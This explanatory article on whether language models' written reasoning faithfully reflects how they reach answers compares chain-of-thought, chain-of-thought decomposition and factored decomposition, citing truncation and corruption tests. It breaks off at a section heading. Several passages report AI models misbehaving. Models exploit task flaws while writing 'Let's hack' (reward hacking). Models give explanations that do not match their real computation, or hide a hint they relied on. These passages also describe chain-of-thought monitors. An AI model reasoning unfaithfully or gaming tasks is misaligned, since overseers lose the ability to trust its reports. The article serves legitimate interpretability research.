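# Faithfulness and Accuracy in Chain-of-Thought, Chain-of-Thought Decomposition and Factored Decomposition

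## Why written reasoning can mislead and why splitting questions might help

Chain-of-thought, chain-of-thought decomposition and factored decomposition are three ways to get a language model to write out reasoning before answering a question. In chain-of-thought, the model writes free prose, and in chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes a list of smaller questions and their answers. Factored decomposition also uses smaller questions, but the model answers each one separately, without access to the original question. Researchers compare the three on accuracy, which is how often the final answer is right, and on faithfulness, which is how well the written reasoning reflects how the model reached that answer.

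A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. It writes a paragraph by repeatedly predicting a piece and adding it to the end. Its context is the text available to it during one call (a single request to the model): the user's question, any instructions or worked examples, and whatever the model has written so far. Each call has its own context, so text from one call affects another only if a person or program copies it across.

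Chain-of-thought (CoT) is free-form, step-by-step reasoning that a model writes in one context before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large model will reason this way after seeing a few worked examples that include the steps. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when its examples gave only final answers. When the examples included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, from 16% to 47%, and has been a standard approach since.

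The steps themselves improved accuracy in those experiments. When Wei and colleagues had the model write its reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, and replacing the steps with a row of dots did no better. They also hoped the steps would provide an "interpretable window" into how the model might have arrived at an answer, though they added that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They read 50 chains that had ended in a correct answer. The logic and arithmetic were correct in 48, and the other two had reached the right number by coincidence. A careful reader can catch those two, but cannot establish from reading alone that the other 48 describe how the model got its answer.

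### What faithfulness means

The usual definition of faithfulness is older than chain-of-thought prompting. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Both differ from the correctness of the answer, since right and wrong answers can each come with a faithful or an unfaithful explanation.

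A sum shows plausibility and faithfulness coming apart. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude, the company's own model, when it added 36 and 59. The researchers traced the activity inside the network and found two paths running in parallel, one producing a rough estimate of the total and the other fixing the last digit. Together they gave 95. Yet when asked for its method, the model described the schoolbook one, with a carried 1. The answer is correct and the explanation would satisfy any teacher, but it is not how the model did the sum. Anthropic suggests a reason: the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, and had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. (This explanation came after the answer, so it is not a chain-of-thought in the strict sense. The tracing method also captures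 only a fraction of the model's computation.)

Reasoning can be incorrect but still faithful, as in a problem from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In an imaginary population, 30% of people own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. What share of the whole population owns at least four? The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then had a model change 24% to 20% in the chain and let the reasoning continue from there. It reached 6%, which was not among the choices, then settled on 4.67%, which was also the final answer. Because the answer followed the faulty reasoning, someone reading the chain would learn something true about why the answer was wrong.

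Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness by how good an explanation looks, because that measures plausibility. They also argue that a test of faithfulness should not depend on the correct answers, since it should work equally well on a model's mistakes. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the better-looking explanations accompany the right outputs, but they would learn nothing about how the system works. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's real reasons.

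They warn against assuming that a method is interpretable by nature, since that claim needs testing like any other. A decomposition's list of subquestions looks easier to inspect than a paragraph of prose, but this is not evidence that it is faithful. They also argue that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness. Comparing procedures fits that advice better than judging any one of them alone.

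### Why overseers want to read the reasoning

The reasoning behind an answer matters more when nobody can check the answer directly, or not in time. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, made this case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, without having watched a series of similar telescopes succeed. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can check whether each study was a randomised trial and whether its subjects were similar to them, well before any effect on their own health appears. People also have to judge long-range forecasts and policy decisions before the results are known. In addition, a system trained only on how good its results look may learn to produce results that look good but are not. Checking the steps helps with both problems,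 provided the written steps are the ones that led to the answer.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) propose automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. They point to models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their tasks. They give two reasons why monitoring might work. On hard enough problems, a model needs the written text as working memory, because the standard architecture can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps without it. On easier problems, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, though that tendency could change. The first reason is much stronger, because when a model can reach the answer without the text, nothing forces the text to have anything to do with the answer.

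Korbak and colleagues also distinguish the chains of thought that ordinary models write when prompted from those of reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. An ordinary model's chain is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. A reasoning model's chain is under less direct pressure, because the training rewards the final answer. Neither gives a complete record, but Korbak and colleagues still consider an incomplete one worth reading as one safeguard among several. Even a fully faithful record would not show an overseer a plan's harmful side effect if that effect never entered the reasoning.

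### Ignored reasoning and biased reasoning

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, look for two kinds of failure.

Ignored reasoning is written reasoning that the final answer does not depend on. Suppose someone asks a model which planet is the largest, and it writes three sentences comparing diameters before it answers Jupiter. It could very likely have answered Jupiter without them, in which case they did not affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning can come before an answer in the text without causing it. Such reasoning might still happen to be accurate, but an overseer has no strong reason to believe it.

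Biased reasoning is reasoning swayed by a feature of the prompt that it never mentions. Anthropic, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer to an exam question before the exam. The student writes down that answer with a plausible derivation and doesn't mention the note. For a language model, the note might be a user's remark that the answer is probably B, or a pattern in the worked examples. When Anthropic traced Claude's internal computation on a hard calculation with a hint about the result, it found that Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to intermediate steps that would lead to it.

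These failures can occur separately. In the exam case, the student's answer may follow from the derivation, so that changing a line of the derivation would change the answer. The fault is in whatever led the student to write that derivation. A test that checks only whether the answer depends on the reasoning would miss this fault.

### Splitting the question

Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent ones. The idea is closely tied to a training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, for questions too hard for a person to judge, such as which of two designs for a public transit system is better. A person would split the question into parts (what each design costs, which passengers it serves badly), pass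 the parts to copies of the current model and combine the replies. The model would then learn to imitate the output of the whole team. The splitting was meant to produce training examples, and Christiano and his co-authors expected the trained model to discard it and perhaps treat the problem as a whole. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, in talks earlier the same year, put more weight on supervising the thinking itself. In his scheme, a different person works on each subquestion for about 15 minutes in an isolated workspace, and sees only the question and the answers to any further subquestions they ask. Nobody works long enough to build up a private understanding of the whole problem, so workers can pass information to each other only through the recorded questions and answers.

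Prompting methods such as least-to-most prompting later had language models break problems into simpler ones too, but their aim was accuracy.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied decomposition as a possible remedy for unfaithful reasoning. One of their questions is whether the band the Shins formed before the band Paramore. Suppose the user wrongly adds that the answer is probably no. In a chain-of-thought, that remark is in the model's context while it writes every step. In factored decomposition, one model call receives only the question of when the Shins formed, and another receives only the question of when Paramore did. Neither call includes the user's opinion, so it can't influence the replies, which are 1996 and 2004. The researchers also expected the model to ignore its reasoning less often, because two dates are clearly relevant to the answer and loose prose may not be.

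The isolation has gaps. The call that writes the subquestions includes the whole prompt, so the user's slant could carry over into them. The call that produces the final answer includes the original question again, and the model can ignore subanswers that do not fit. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge the second gap but expect it to do less harm than reasoning that was biased from the start.

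Answering subquestions in separate contexts may also reduce accuracy, because it keeps out helpful details as well as misleading remarks. The model in their experiment sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole. Stuhlmüller gave the hard case of an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader reaches it with concepts built up over the earlier chapters, but a series of strangers working for 15 minutes each would have to write all of those concepts down for one another. He did not claim to know how they could do this. Chain-of-thought decomposition is a compromise between excluding misleading context and keeping helpful context, since it uses subquestions and subanswers but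 leaves everything in one context.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran the only experiment that compares all three procedures on both faithfulness and accuracy. They found that as the structure became stricter, the reasoning became more faithful by their overall score and the answers less accurate.

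## How the three procedures work

Every question in the 2023 experiment is multiple choice. In all three procedures, the model finishes by supplying the letter that completes the sentence "The correct answer is choice (". The procedures differ in what the model writes before that point and in what text is in its context while it writes.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues write the question as *q*, the final answer as *a*, and the reasoning *x* as a list of steps, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. A step is roughly a sentence in a chain-of-thought, and a subquestion with its subanswer in both kinds of decomposition. The tests of faithfulness cut or alter the reasoning one step at a time, so the size of a step affects what they measure.

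### Chain-of-thought

The context begins with a set of worked examples, followed by the question and its answer choices. The model continues from the words "Let's think step by step" and writes its whole chain of thought in one go. The researchers then append a fixed request for the single most likely answer, and the model supplies the letter. When it answers, its context still holds the question, the choices and every step of the chain.

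The worked examples show the model what style to follow. One example has a question about the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player with the NBA's all-time scoring record. Its chain has three numbered steps: the player is LeBron James, his wife is Savannah Brinson, and so the maiden name is Brinson. The chain then ends by stating the answer, choice C. A model that copies this style states a letter before it is asked for one, and then only has to repeat that letter when asked.

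### Chain-of-thought decomposition

Like chain-of-thought, CoT decomposition keeps everything in one context, but the researchers instruct the model to break the question into subquestions and put each subquestion and subanswer between tags. The model answers each subquestion before writing the next. When it has enough information, it writes a finish marker. The researchers then add the same request for an answer as in chain-of-thought.

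For the basketball question, the subquestions in the demonstration are who holds the record (LeBron James), what his wife's first name is (Savannah), and what Savannah James's maiden name is (Brinson). The finish marker comes right after the last subanswer. Unlike the free-form chain, this reasoning never names one of the lettered choices, so the model still has to match that subanswer to a choice.

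The instructions call for self-contained subquestions, but the procedure does not depend on them, because a vague subquestion does little harm when the original question is a few lines further up. The instructions also discourage trivial subquestions and state that someone will evaluate the decomposition on its simplicity, conciseness and correctness as well as on the final answer.

### Factored decomposition

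In factored decomposition, the model works through several calls with separate contexts:

1. **Decomposition.** The model receives the original question and its choices, and writes a numbered list of subquestions. A subquestion may contain a placeholder that stands for the answer to another subquestion.
2. **Subquestion-answering.** Each subquestion without a placeholder goes to the model in a fresh context, and the model answers it there.
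3. **Updating the list.** The subanswers go back into the context where the model wrote the list. The model writes a new list of the subquestions that remain. It can copy a subquestion, drop it, or edit it by replacing a placeholder with the answer.
4. **Repetition.** Answering and updating alternate until the model writes a finish marker to show that it has what it needs.
5. **Recomposition.** In another fresh context, the model receives the original question, the choices, and all the subquestions with their subanswers. It then supplies the letter.

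In the basketball example, the model first lists three subquestions: which player has the all-time scoring record, who the wife of [answer 1] is, and what the maiden name of [answer 2] is. Only the first can be answered without an earlier answer, and the model answers it in a separate call with "LeBron James". It then rewrites the list with his name in the second subquestion, and answers that in a new call with "Savannah James". After another rewrite, it answers "What is the maiden name of Savannah James?" with "Brinson", in a call that doesn't mention basketball. The model then writes the finish marker and chooses C in the recomposition call. This takes eight calls: one to write the list, three to answer subquestions, three to update the list or end it, and one to recompose.

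Subquestions that do not depend on each other can go out together. Another example asks for the sum of the largest prime number and the largest odd number between 1 and 10. The model plans five subquestions. In the first round, separate calls list the primes and the odd numbers. In the second round, separate calls pick the largest number from each list, 7 and 9, and in the third round a call adds them to get 16. (The printed example contains a slip: the second subquestion has a placeholder for its own answer. The later rounds show that it should refer to the list of primes.)

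Factored decomposition requires self-contained subquestions, and its instructions emphasize this much more than those for CoT decomposition. The model is told that somebody else will have to answer each subquestion without seeing the original problem. It should never write "the teacher" or "the father" without saying who that is, and should quote any relevant passage in full.

The calls that answer subquestions have their own instructions and a handful of their own examples, which are plain questions without lettered choices, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. If the model lacks the context to answer and cannot make a reasonable guess, it should write "Unknown", as it does in an example that asks for "the dog's name". It may also reason step by step before giving a result. In one example, it goes through the numbers 1 to 4 to count the primes below 5, then gives the result, 2, between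 tags.

The subanswers in the printed samples are mostly short and include no step-by-step reasoning. Only the tagged result appears to leave the isolated context. If so, factored decomposition can contain small chains-of-thought that are missing from the collected reasoning. An overseer could check each subanswer against the facts but could not see how the model reached it.

In factored decomposition, the recomposition instructions tell the model that the subanswers "have been carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy" and that it should defer to them on all matters. Neither of the other procedures has such an instruction. The subanswers come from the same model, and no step checks whether they are true. The instruction makes the final answer more likely to follow the reasoning. If the answer depends more on the reasoning in factored decomposition than in the other procedures,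 the difference may be partly due to this instruction rather than to the separate contexts.

### One question in all three procedures

The question about the Shins and Paramore has two choices, (A) Yes and (B) No. A free-form chain of thought for it might read as follows. This one is an invented illustration in the style of the worked examples, not the output of a model:

> 1) The Shins are an American indie rock band that formed in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1996. 2) Paramore is an American rock band that formed in Franklin, Tennessee, in 2004. 3) 1996 is earlier than 2004, so The Shins formed before Paramore. The answer is (A): Yes.

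Radhakrishnan and colleagues reproduce the model's output for CoT decomposition. The model generated a subquestion about when the Shins formed, with the answer 1996, and another about when Paramore formed, with the answer 2004. It then wrote the finish marker and chose A.

Their sample of factored decomposition shows only the last stage, but the earlier ones can be inferred from the algorithm. The model lists the same two subquestions. Neither contains a placeholder, so two separate calls can answer them in parallel. Both dates are returned to the first context, where the model writes the finish marker. In recomposition, the model receives the original question with the two dates and chooses A. If nothing needs rewording, the procedure takes five calls.

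The two decompositions contain the same facts, and a reader who saw only the finished reasoning could not tell which procedure had produced it. Both omit the comparison between 1996 and 2004, which the free-form chain includes. The model makes that comparison when it picks the letter, but doesn't write it down. The same thing happens in a figure where Radhakrishnan and colleagues show all three procedures on the question of whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the free-form chain, the model writes that a 150-pound dog is far too big. The decompositions give only the height of a Great Dane (32 to 36 inches) and the depth of a pouch (about 12 inches), without comparing them.

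Any reader can supply those missing comparisons, but the last step is sometimes harder to reconstruct. For a question about when you should watch out for vampires, the correct choice is that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. In factored decomposition, the model collected subanswers that vampires do not exist, that they are active at night and affected by the phase of the moon, and that the time to watch out is during a new moon. It then chose "in dark places". The subanswers support other choices at least as well, and the written reasoning doesn't explain why the model chose this one.

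### What is in the context at each step

Radhakrishnan and colleagues' prompt formats show what the model's context contains at each step of each procedure. In this table, "original question" includes the answer choices and any remark from the user. Every context also contains instructions, worked examples or both.

| Procedure | Step | Original question in context? | Other text in context |
|---|---|---|---|
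| Chain-of-thought | Writing the chain | Yes | The chain so far |
| Chain-of-thought | Giving the answer | Yes | The whole chain |
| CoT decomposition | Writing subquestions and subanswers | Yes | All earlier subquestions and subanswers |
| CoT decomposition | Giving the answer | Yes | All subquestions and subanswers |
| Factored decomposition | Writing and updating the list | Yes | Earlier lists and the subanswers so far |
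| Factored decomposition | Answering one subquestion | **No** | That subquestion, with any earlier answers filled in |
| Factored decomposition | Recomposition | Yes | All subquestions and subanswers |

The original question is missing from only one row, so only the subanswers are isolated from it. A model using CoT decomposition draws each subanswer from *p*(*a*ᵢ | *q*, earlier pairs, *q*ᵢ), where the bar means "given" and *q*ᵢ is the subquestion. In factored decomposition, it draws each subanswer from *p*(*a*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ). In all three procedures, it draws the final answer from *p*(*a* | *q*, *x*), so the original question can always affect that answer directly as well as through the reasoning.

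A misleading remark in the original question also stays in the context each time the model uses the subanswers so far to update the list of subquestions. If the remark slants the choice of subquestions, the subanswers could be one-sided as a set, even if each one is true.

Isolation may also remove less than it seems to. In one worked example, the original question is whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and the only subquestion repeats it almost word for word. The isolated call loses the lettered choices and any surrounding remark, but it still has the whole question. The model also often worked by elimination, as many of its examples did, asking about each answer choice in turn. For a question about a shoe that changes form at a certain heat, it asked whether "the melting range of that item" would describe this, then whether "the visual design of the shoe" would. Such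 subquestions carry the text of the choices into the isolated contexts.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, study stricter pipelines in which every call after the first, including the last, receives only the previous call's output. They also point out that the 2023 comparison changed both the structure of the calls and the information each call received. Factored decomposition withholds the original question from the calls that answer subquestions, but it also replaces the single continuous text of CoT decomposition with a planned list, several calls and new instructions. The 2023 experiment did not include a version with separate calls that all receive the original question, so it cannot show how much of any difference comes from isolating the calls.

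### The model, the questions and the examples

The researchers used one model throughout, built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023. They had fine-tuned it to be helpful with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the preference model scores highly. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the researchers' model was an ordinary model that reasons when prompted, not a reasoning model.

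The researchers sampled each piece of text according to the model's probabilities, choosing only from the most likely pieces that together made up 95% of the probability. They used a temperature of 0.8, which favours the likelier pieces somewhat more. They also used best-of-5 sampling, in which the model produced five samples and the researchers kept the one scored highest by the preference model from its own training. A preference model gives higher scores to text that people like, so this selection may favour plausible reasoning over faithful reasoning. However, it applied to all three procedures, so it does not obviously favour any one of them.

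The researchers drew 300 questions at random from the test set of each of four existing collections, for a total of 1,200. HotpotQA contains questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The researchers kept only its yes-or-no questions, because the rest would have been hard to turn into multiple choice. StrategyQA contains questions whose steps a reader has to infer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The researchers picked these two collections because they suit step-by-step reasoning and decomposition. To test other kinds of question, they added OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

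The questions and prompts limit what the experiment can show. Every HotpotQA and StrategyQA question in it has two choices, so a random guess is right half the time. The prompts contain no reference texts, so the model has to recall facts, such as a band's founding date, from its training. Splitting a question might help the model recall and combine the right facts, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

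All three procedures used the same 14 questions as worked examples, with the reasoning in each procedure's own format. The researchers had originally chosen these questions for factored decomposition. They began with simple examples of their own, then added questions from the training sets of the four collections for variety and to correct mistakes they had noticed, such as subquestions that made no sense on their own. To get good reasoning for the examples, they sampled from a model until the steps were valid, or edited the steps by hand.

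This shared set keeps the comparison fairly clean, because no procedure benefits from examples about easier or more relevant topics. If the choice of questions favoured any procedure, it was probably factored decomposition, so careless prompting is less likely to explain that procedure's lower accuracy.

The experiment also had two baselines in which the model answered without writing out reasoning. In the few-shot baseline, the model saw the same 14 example questions with only their answers, and in the zero-shot baseline it saw no examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues consider few-shot the more relevant baseline because the reasoning procedures also include examples, so a comparison with zero-shot would mix the effect of the examples with the effect of the reasoning.

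### Why the researchers expected more faithful reasoning

Factored decomposition is meant to reduce biased reasoning by keeping the source of the bias out of the isolated calls. If the user wrongly suggests that the Shins did not form first, the call for Paramore's formation date contains neither that suggestion nor any mention of the Shins. The model could still get the date wrong, but it could not tailor the error to that suggestion.

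The argument that factored decomposition reduces ignored reasoning depends on the links between steps. A later subquestion often includes the answer to an earlier one. If the first call in the basketball example had wrongly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, the next call would have asked about his wife, carrying the mistake forward. The researchers expected the subanswers to have a similarly clear relationship to the final answer. That link is weaker, since the model could still answer from memory at recomposition. The instruction to defer to the subanswers discourages this but cannot prevent it.

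The case for CoT decomposition is weaker. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a biased set of subquestions and subanswers may be harder for a model to write than a biased passage of prose, and that the model may answer a subquestion without the misleading feature much as it would in isolation. Both are guesses about how the model responds to a format, and nothing in the procedure enforces them. When the model writes Paramore's founding date, its context contains the user's suggestion and the date it has just given for the Shins, so it has enough information to make up a false date that supports the suggestion. The argument about ignored reasoning applies better here, because later subquestions can still build on earlier subanswers. Even so, the model's answer could be fixed from the start, and the model could write subquestions that lead to it.

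In a comment on *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the post that announced the paper, a reader asked whether there was a theory of why CoT decomposition helps. Ansh Radhakrishnan, the paper's first author, replied, "Honestly, I don't think we have any very compelling ones!" (*All of Ansh Radhakrishnan's Comments + Replies*). Radhakrishnan mentioned that reasoning might be harder to ignore in an explicit question-and-answer format, but added that the team did not have a good understanding of why the format helps.

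## Tests that cut or corrupt the reasoning

If an answer depends on the reasoning written before it, tampering with that reasoning should sometimes change the answer. Lanham and colleagues used this principle to design two tests of whether a model ignores its reasoning. In early answering, they cut a chain-of-thought short and ask for the answer. In adding mistakes, they put an error into the chain and let the model continue from there. They applied both tests only to free-form chains. Radhakrishnan and colleagues adapted the tests to all three procedures and called the resulting scores truncation sensitivity and corruption sensitivity. A higher score on either means that the answer depends more on the reasoning.

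### Cutting the reasoning short

Radhakrishnan and colleagues take a finished piece of reasoning and make shortened versions of it, starting with an empty text and adding one step at a time (*x*₁, then *x*₁ and *x*₂, and so on). They put each version into the prompt in place of the original, and the model has to answer without writing any more reasoning. They then check whether it picks the same letter as it did with the full text, regardless of whether that letter is correct.

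For the question about the Shins and Paramore, the decomposed reasoning has two steps, one for each founding date. The model answers the question three times, with no dates, with one date and with both. If it answers "Yes" every time, it did not need the written dates to reach that answer. If it answers "No" with no dates and "Yes" with both, the dates changed its answer.

Over many questions, this produces a curve. The horizontal axis is the share of the reasoning that the model received, and the vertical axis is the percentage of answers that match the original. The curve ends at 100%, because the full reasoning gives the original answer. Truncation sensitivity is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 100%. The researchers approximate it with a trapezoidal sum, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips between them and the 100% line:

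> score = Σ (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) × ½ [(100 − *y*ᵢ₋₁) + (100 − *y*ᵢ)]

Here *t*ᵢ is the share of reasoning kept, from 0 to 1, and *y*ᵢ is the percentage of matching answers at that point. Two invented curves show how it works:

| Reasoning kept | Matching answers, curve A | Matching answers, curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 70% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

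The score is the average gap between the curve and 100%. On curve A, the gaps are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. The four strips have average heights of 35, 25, 15 and 5, and each is 0.25 wide, so the score is 0.25 × 80 = 20. This means that cutting the reasoning at a random point changes about 20% of the answers. Curve B starts at the same place, but its average heights are 25, 7.5, 2.5 and 0, so its score is 8.75. Its score is lower because 90% of the answers already match the final ones after the first quarter of the reasoning, compared with 70% on curve A.

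Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported scores of 10.8 for chain-of-thought, 11.7 for CoT decomposition and 20.5 for factored decomposition, so a random cut changed about one answer in nine for chain-of-thought and one in five for factored decomposition. With chain-of-thought and CoT decomposition, which each use a single context, the model usually reached its final answer early in the reasoning.

A score near 100 was never possible, because the model could answer most of these questions correctly with no reasoning at all, which is the condition at the left edge of the curve. Half of the questions also had only two choices, so a blind guess would often match. The difference between 10.8 and 20.5 is therefore larger than it looks on a scale of 0 to 100.

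The kind of question can matter more than the format. On free-form chains alone, Lanham and colleagues found truncation scores equivalent to 2 for easy school science and 44 for algebra word problems. A plain chain-of-thought about algebra may therefore affect the answer far more than a factored decomposition about general knowledge, though the comparison is rough because Lanham and colleagues used a different model and combined chains of different lengths in another way. A high score also did not mean that the reasoning helped. One set of logic questions had the second-highest truncation score of the eight sets tested, but chain-of-thought raised accuracy on it by only about one percentage point.

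A model may also change its answer because truncated reasoning is unlike its usual input, as Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a probable case. Cutting a multi-step procedure after the second step lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%. That was below the 44.7% the model scored from memory alone, so the cut had probably broken the output format as well as removing information.

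The damage should be milder in the 2023 experiment, where the cuts fell between steps and the researchers supplied the request for an answer themselves. But in factored decomposition, when the cut leaves no subanswers, the recomposition instructions still tell the model to defer to them, which may account for some of the 20.5.

### Planting a mistake

For the corruption test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues choose a step at random and have the same model, in a separate context, produce a version with a mistake in it. They discard everything after that step, and the model writes the rest again with the mistake in place. Then it answers the original question. They do this at three different random positions in each piece of reasoning. Corruption sensitivity is the share of answers that change:

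> score = 100 × (number of corrupted samples with a changed answer) ÷ (number of corrupted samples)

One question was whether Bright Eyes and Disturbed are both rock bands from America. The model's original chain placed them in Omaha and Chicago, and it answered yes. In the corrupted version, the second line described Disturbed as a British hip hop band from London. The model then wrote that the two were not both American rock bands, and answered no.

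Corruption changed 9.6% of answers for chain-of-thought, 28.7% for CoT decomposition and 33.6% for factored decomposition. Not every planted mistake ought to change the answer, though. If the altered line had moved Disturbed from Chicago to Boston, "yes" would still have been correct. Looking through the corrupted samples, the researchers judged that over two-thirds contained an error that should almost certainly have led to a different answer. Dividing by two-thirds gives a rough idea of how much of the possible change occurred:

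| Procedure | Truncation sensitivity | Corruption sensitivity | Corruption as a share of a two-thirds ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 10.8 | 9.6% | 14% |
| CoT decomposition | 11.7 | 28.7% | 43% |
| Factored decomposition | 20.5 | 33.6% | 50% |

The last column assumes the same ceiling for all three procedures because the researchers gave only one figure. They reasonably concluded that their scores probably understate how sensitive the answers are. Even with the correction, though, about half of the serious errors in factored decomposition left the answer unchanged.

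### Ignoring an error or repairing it

A model may give the same answer after its reasoning is corrupted because it ignores the corrupted text when it picks a letter, or because it corrects the reasoning in the remaining steps. In one chain about what happens to a person who sees a full moon, the planted line said that the person would turn into a wolf or werewolf. The model's next lines dismissed a link with crime as an urban myth and concluded that nothing special happens, and the model chose that answer, as it had before. The final answer agreed with the written conclusion, so the model did not ignore its reasoning at the last step, though the chain contradicted itself without comment. The test counts this the same as a chain that the model never used.

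Models often recover from errors in reasoning written as free prose. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, found that models recovered more often when the error was obvious and when the context held more evidence for the correct answer. Some recoveries were unfaithful, meaning the model reached the right answer even though its written reasoning was invalid.

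Reasoning models correct errors even more reliably. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata interfered with the chains of nine such models, for instance by adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. They used only problems that all the models had solved before. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of eight attempts. They often wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right" just after the inserted text. These results bear on only one of the 2023 figures, the 9.6% for free-form chains, and suggest that a low score there partly reflects error correction.

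The model can also repair a planted mistake in factored decomposition. For the question about a shoe that changes form at a certain heat, the planted mistake was a subanswer that this heat would not be the shoe's melting range. The other subanswers had already ruled out every other choice. The model added a subquestion about whether none of the choices could be right, and an isolated call returned "The melting range, or none of these". At recomposition, the model chose the melting range, as it had originally.

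### Why CoT decomposition gains on only one test

On truncation, factored decomposition scored 9.7 points higher than chain-of-thought, while CoT decomposition scored only 0.9 points higher, or 9% of that gap. On corruption, factored decomposition scored 24 points higher than chain-of-thought and CoT decomposition scored 19.1 points higher, or 80% of the gap. If the question-and-answer format simply made the model rely more on its reasoning, both of CoT decomposition's scores should have risen.

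One likely reason is that a false fact can conflict with the model's memory, while a missing fact does not. If a cut removes Paramore's founding date, the model can still recall it, but if the context gives a false date, the model has to choose between that date and the one it remembers. The format may make the model more likely to accept a wrong subanswer without making it much more dependent on having subanswers.

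CoT decomposition also gives the model less opportunity to correct a mistake, because a wrong subanswer is followed by a new subquestion, often about something else, while the next sentence in a free-form chain can contradict the mistake. When the planted subanswer was that Boy George was a Conservative politician, the model wrote nothing further and answered that he and Kyosuke Himuro were not both musicians.

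Another result from von Recum and colleagues fits this explanation. When they had a different model reword a chain while keeping its content, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 7%, and the models reached fewer correct answers. The style of the reasoning affected recovery even without a planted error. A list of short, confident subanswers may also hinder recovery, although nobody has tested this on CoT decomposition.

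The mistakes also differed between formats. In a free-form chain, the model could alter any step, including a line of background. In CoT decomposition, it had to keep the subquestion and falsify the subanswer. In factored decomposition, it received only the subquestion and was told to answer it incorrectly. Mistakes in the decompositions were therefore always in a subanswer, which probably raised the scores of both decomposition methods. However, one of the three examples of a "mistaken" subanswer in the CoT decomposition prompt is identical to the correct one, which may have led the model to leave some subanswers unchanged and so lowered that method's score. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of the format.

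Factored decomposition is meant to do better on truncation because the model answers each subquestion in an isolated call, so it cannot shape the subanswers to suit an answer it already favours. The final answer then changes as the subanswers arrive. The method's much better result could also have come from poorer subanswers leading the model to abandon answers it would have got right, or from the instruction to defer to the subanswers.

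Later evidence makes the instruction a less likely explanation. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate results into the answer, so every edit has exactly one correct response. In its fact-checking task, the intermediate results are answers to yes-or-no subquestions. The models' verdicts agreed with their own subanswers about 70% of the time. In fewer than half of cases, the verdicts agreed with the subanswers both before and after the researchers edited them. The models did not rewrite any reasoning after the edit, so they had no chance to repair the text.

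Somov and colleagues then told two of the models, in capital letters, to treat the edited structure as the ultimate truth. In fact-checking, the combined score rose from 26% to 35% for one and fell from 31% to 21% for the other. The models and prompts differ from those in the 2023 experiment, but telling a model to defer evidently does not guarantee that it will. Having a program apply the rule to the subanswers instead almost closed the gap. Both decompositions in the 2023 experiment leave that step to the model.

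The choice of model can also matter a great deal. With the structured procedure in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, a planted mistake cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 64%. For three Claude models, the effect ranged from a 7% loss to a 3% gain. The 2023 scores come from a single model, so the gaps between procedures may differ in size on other models.

### Exceptions among the four question sets

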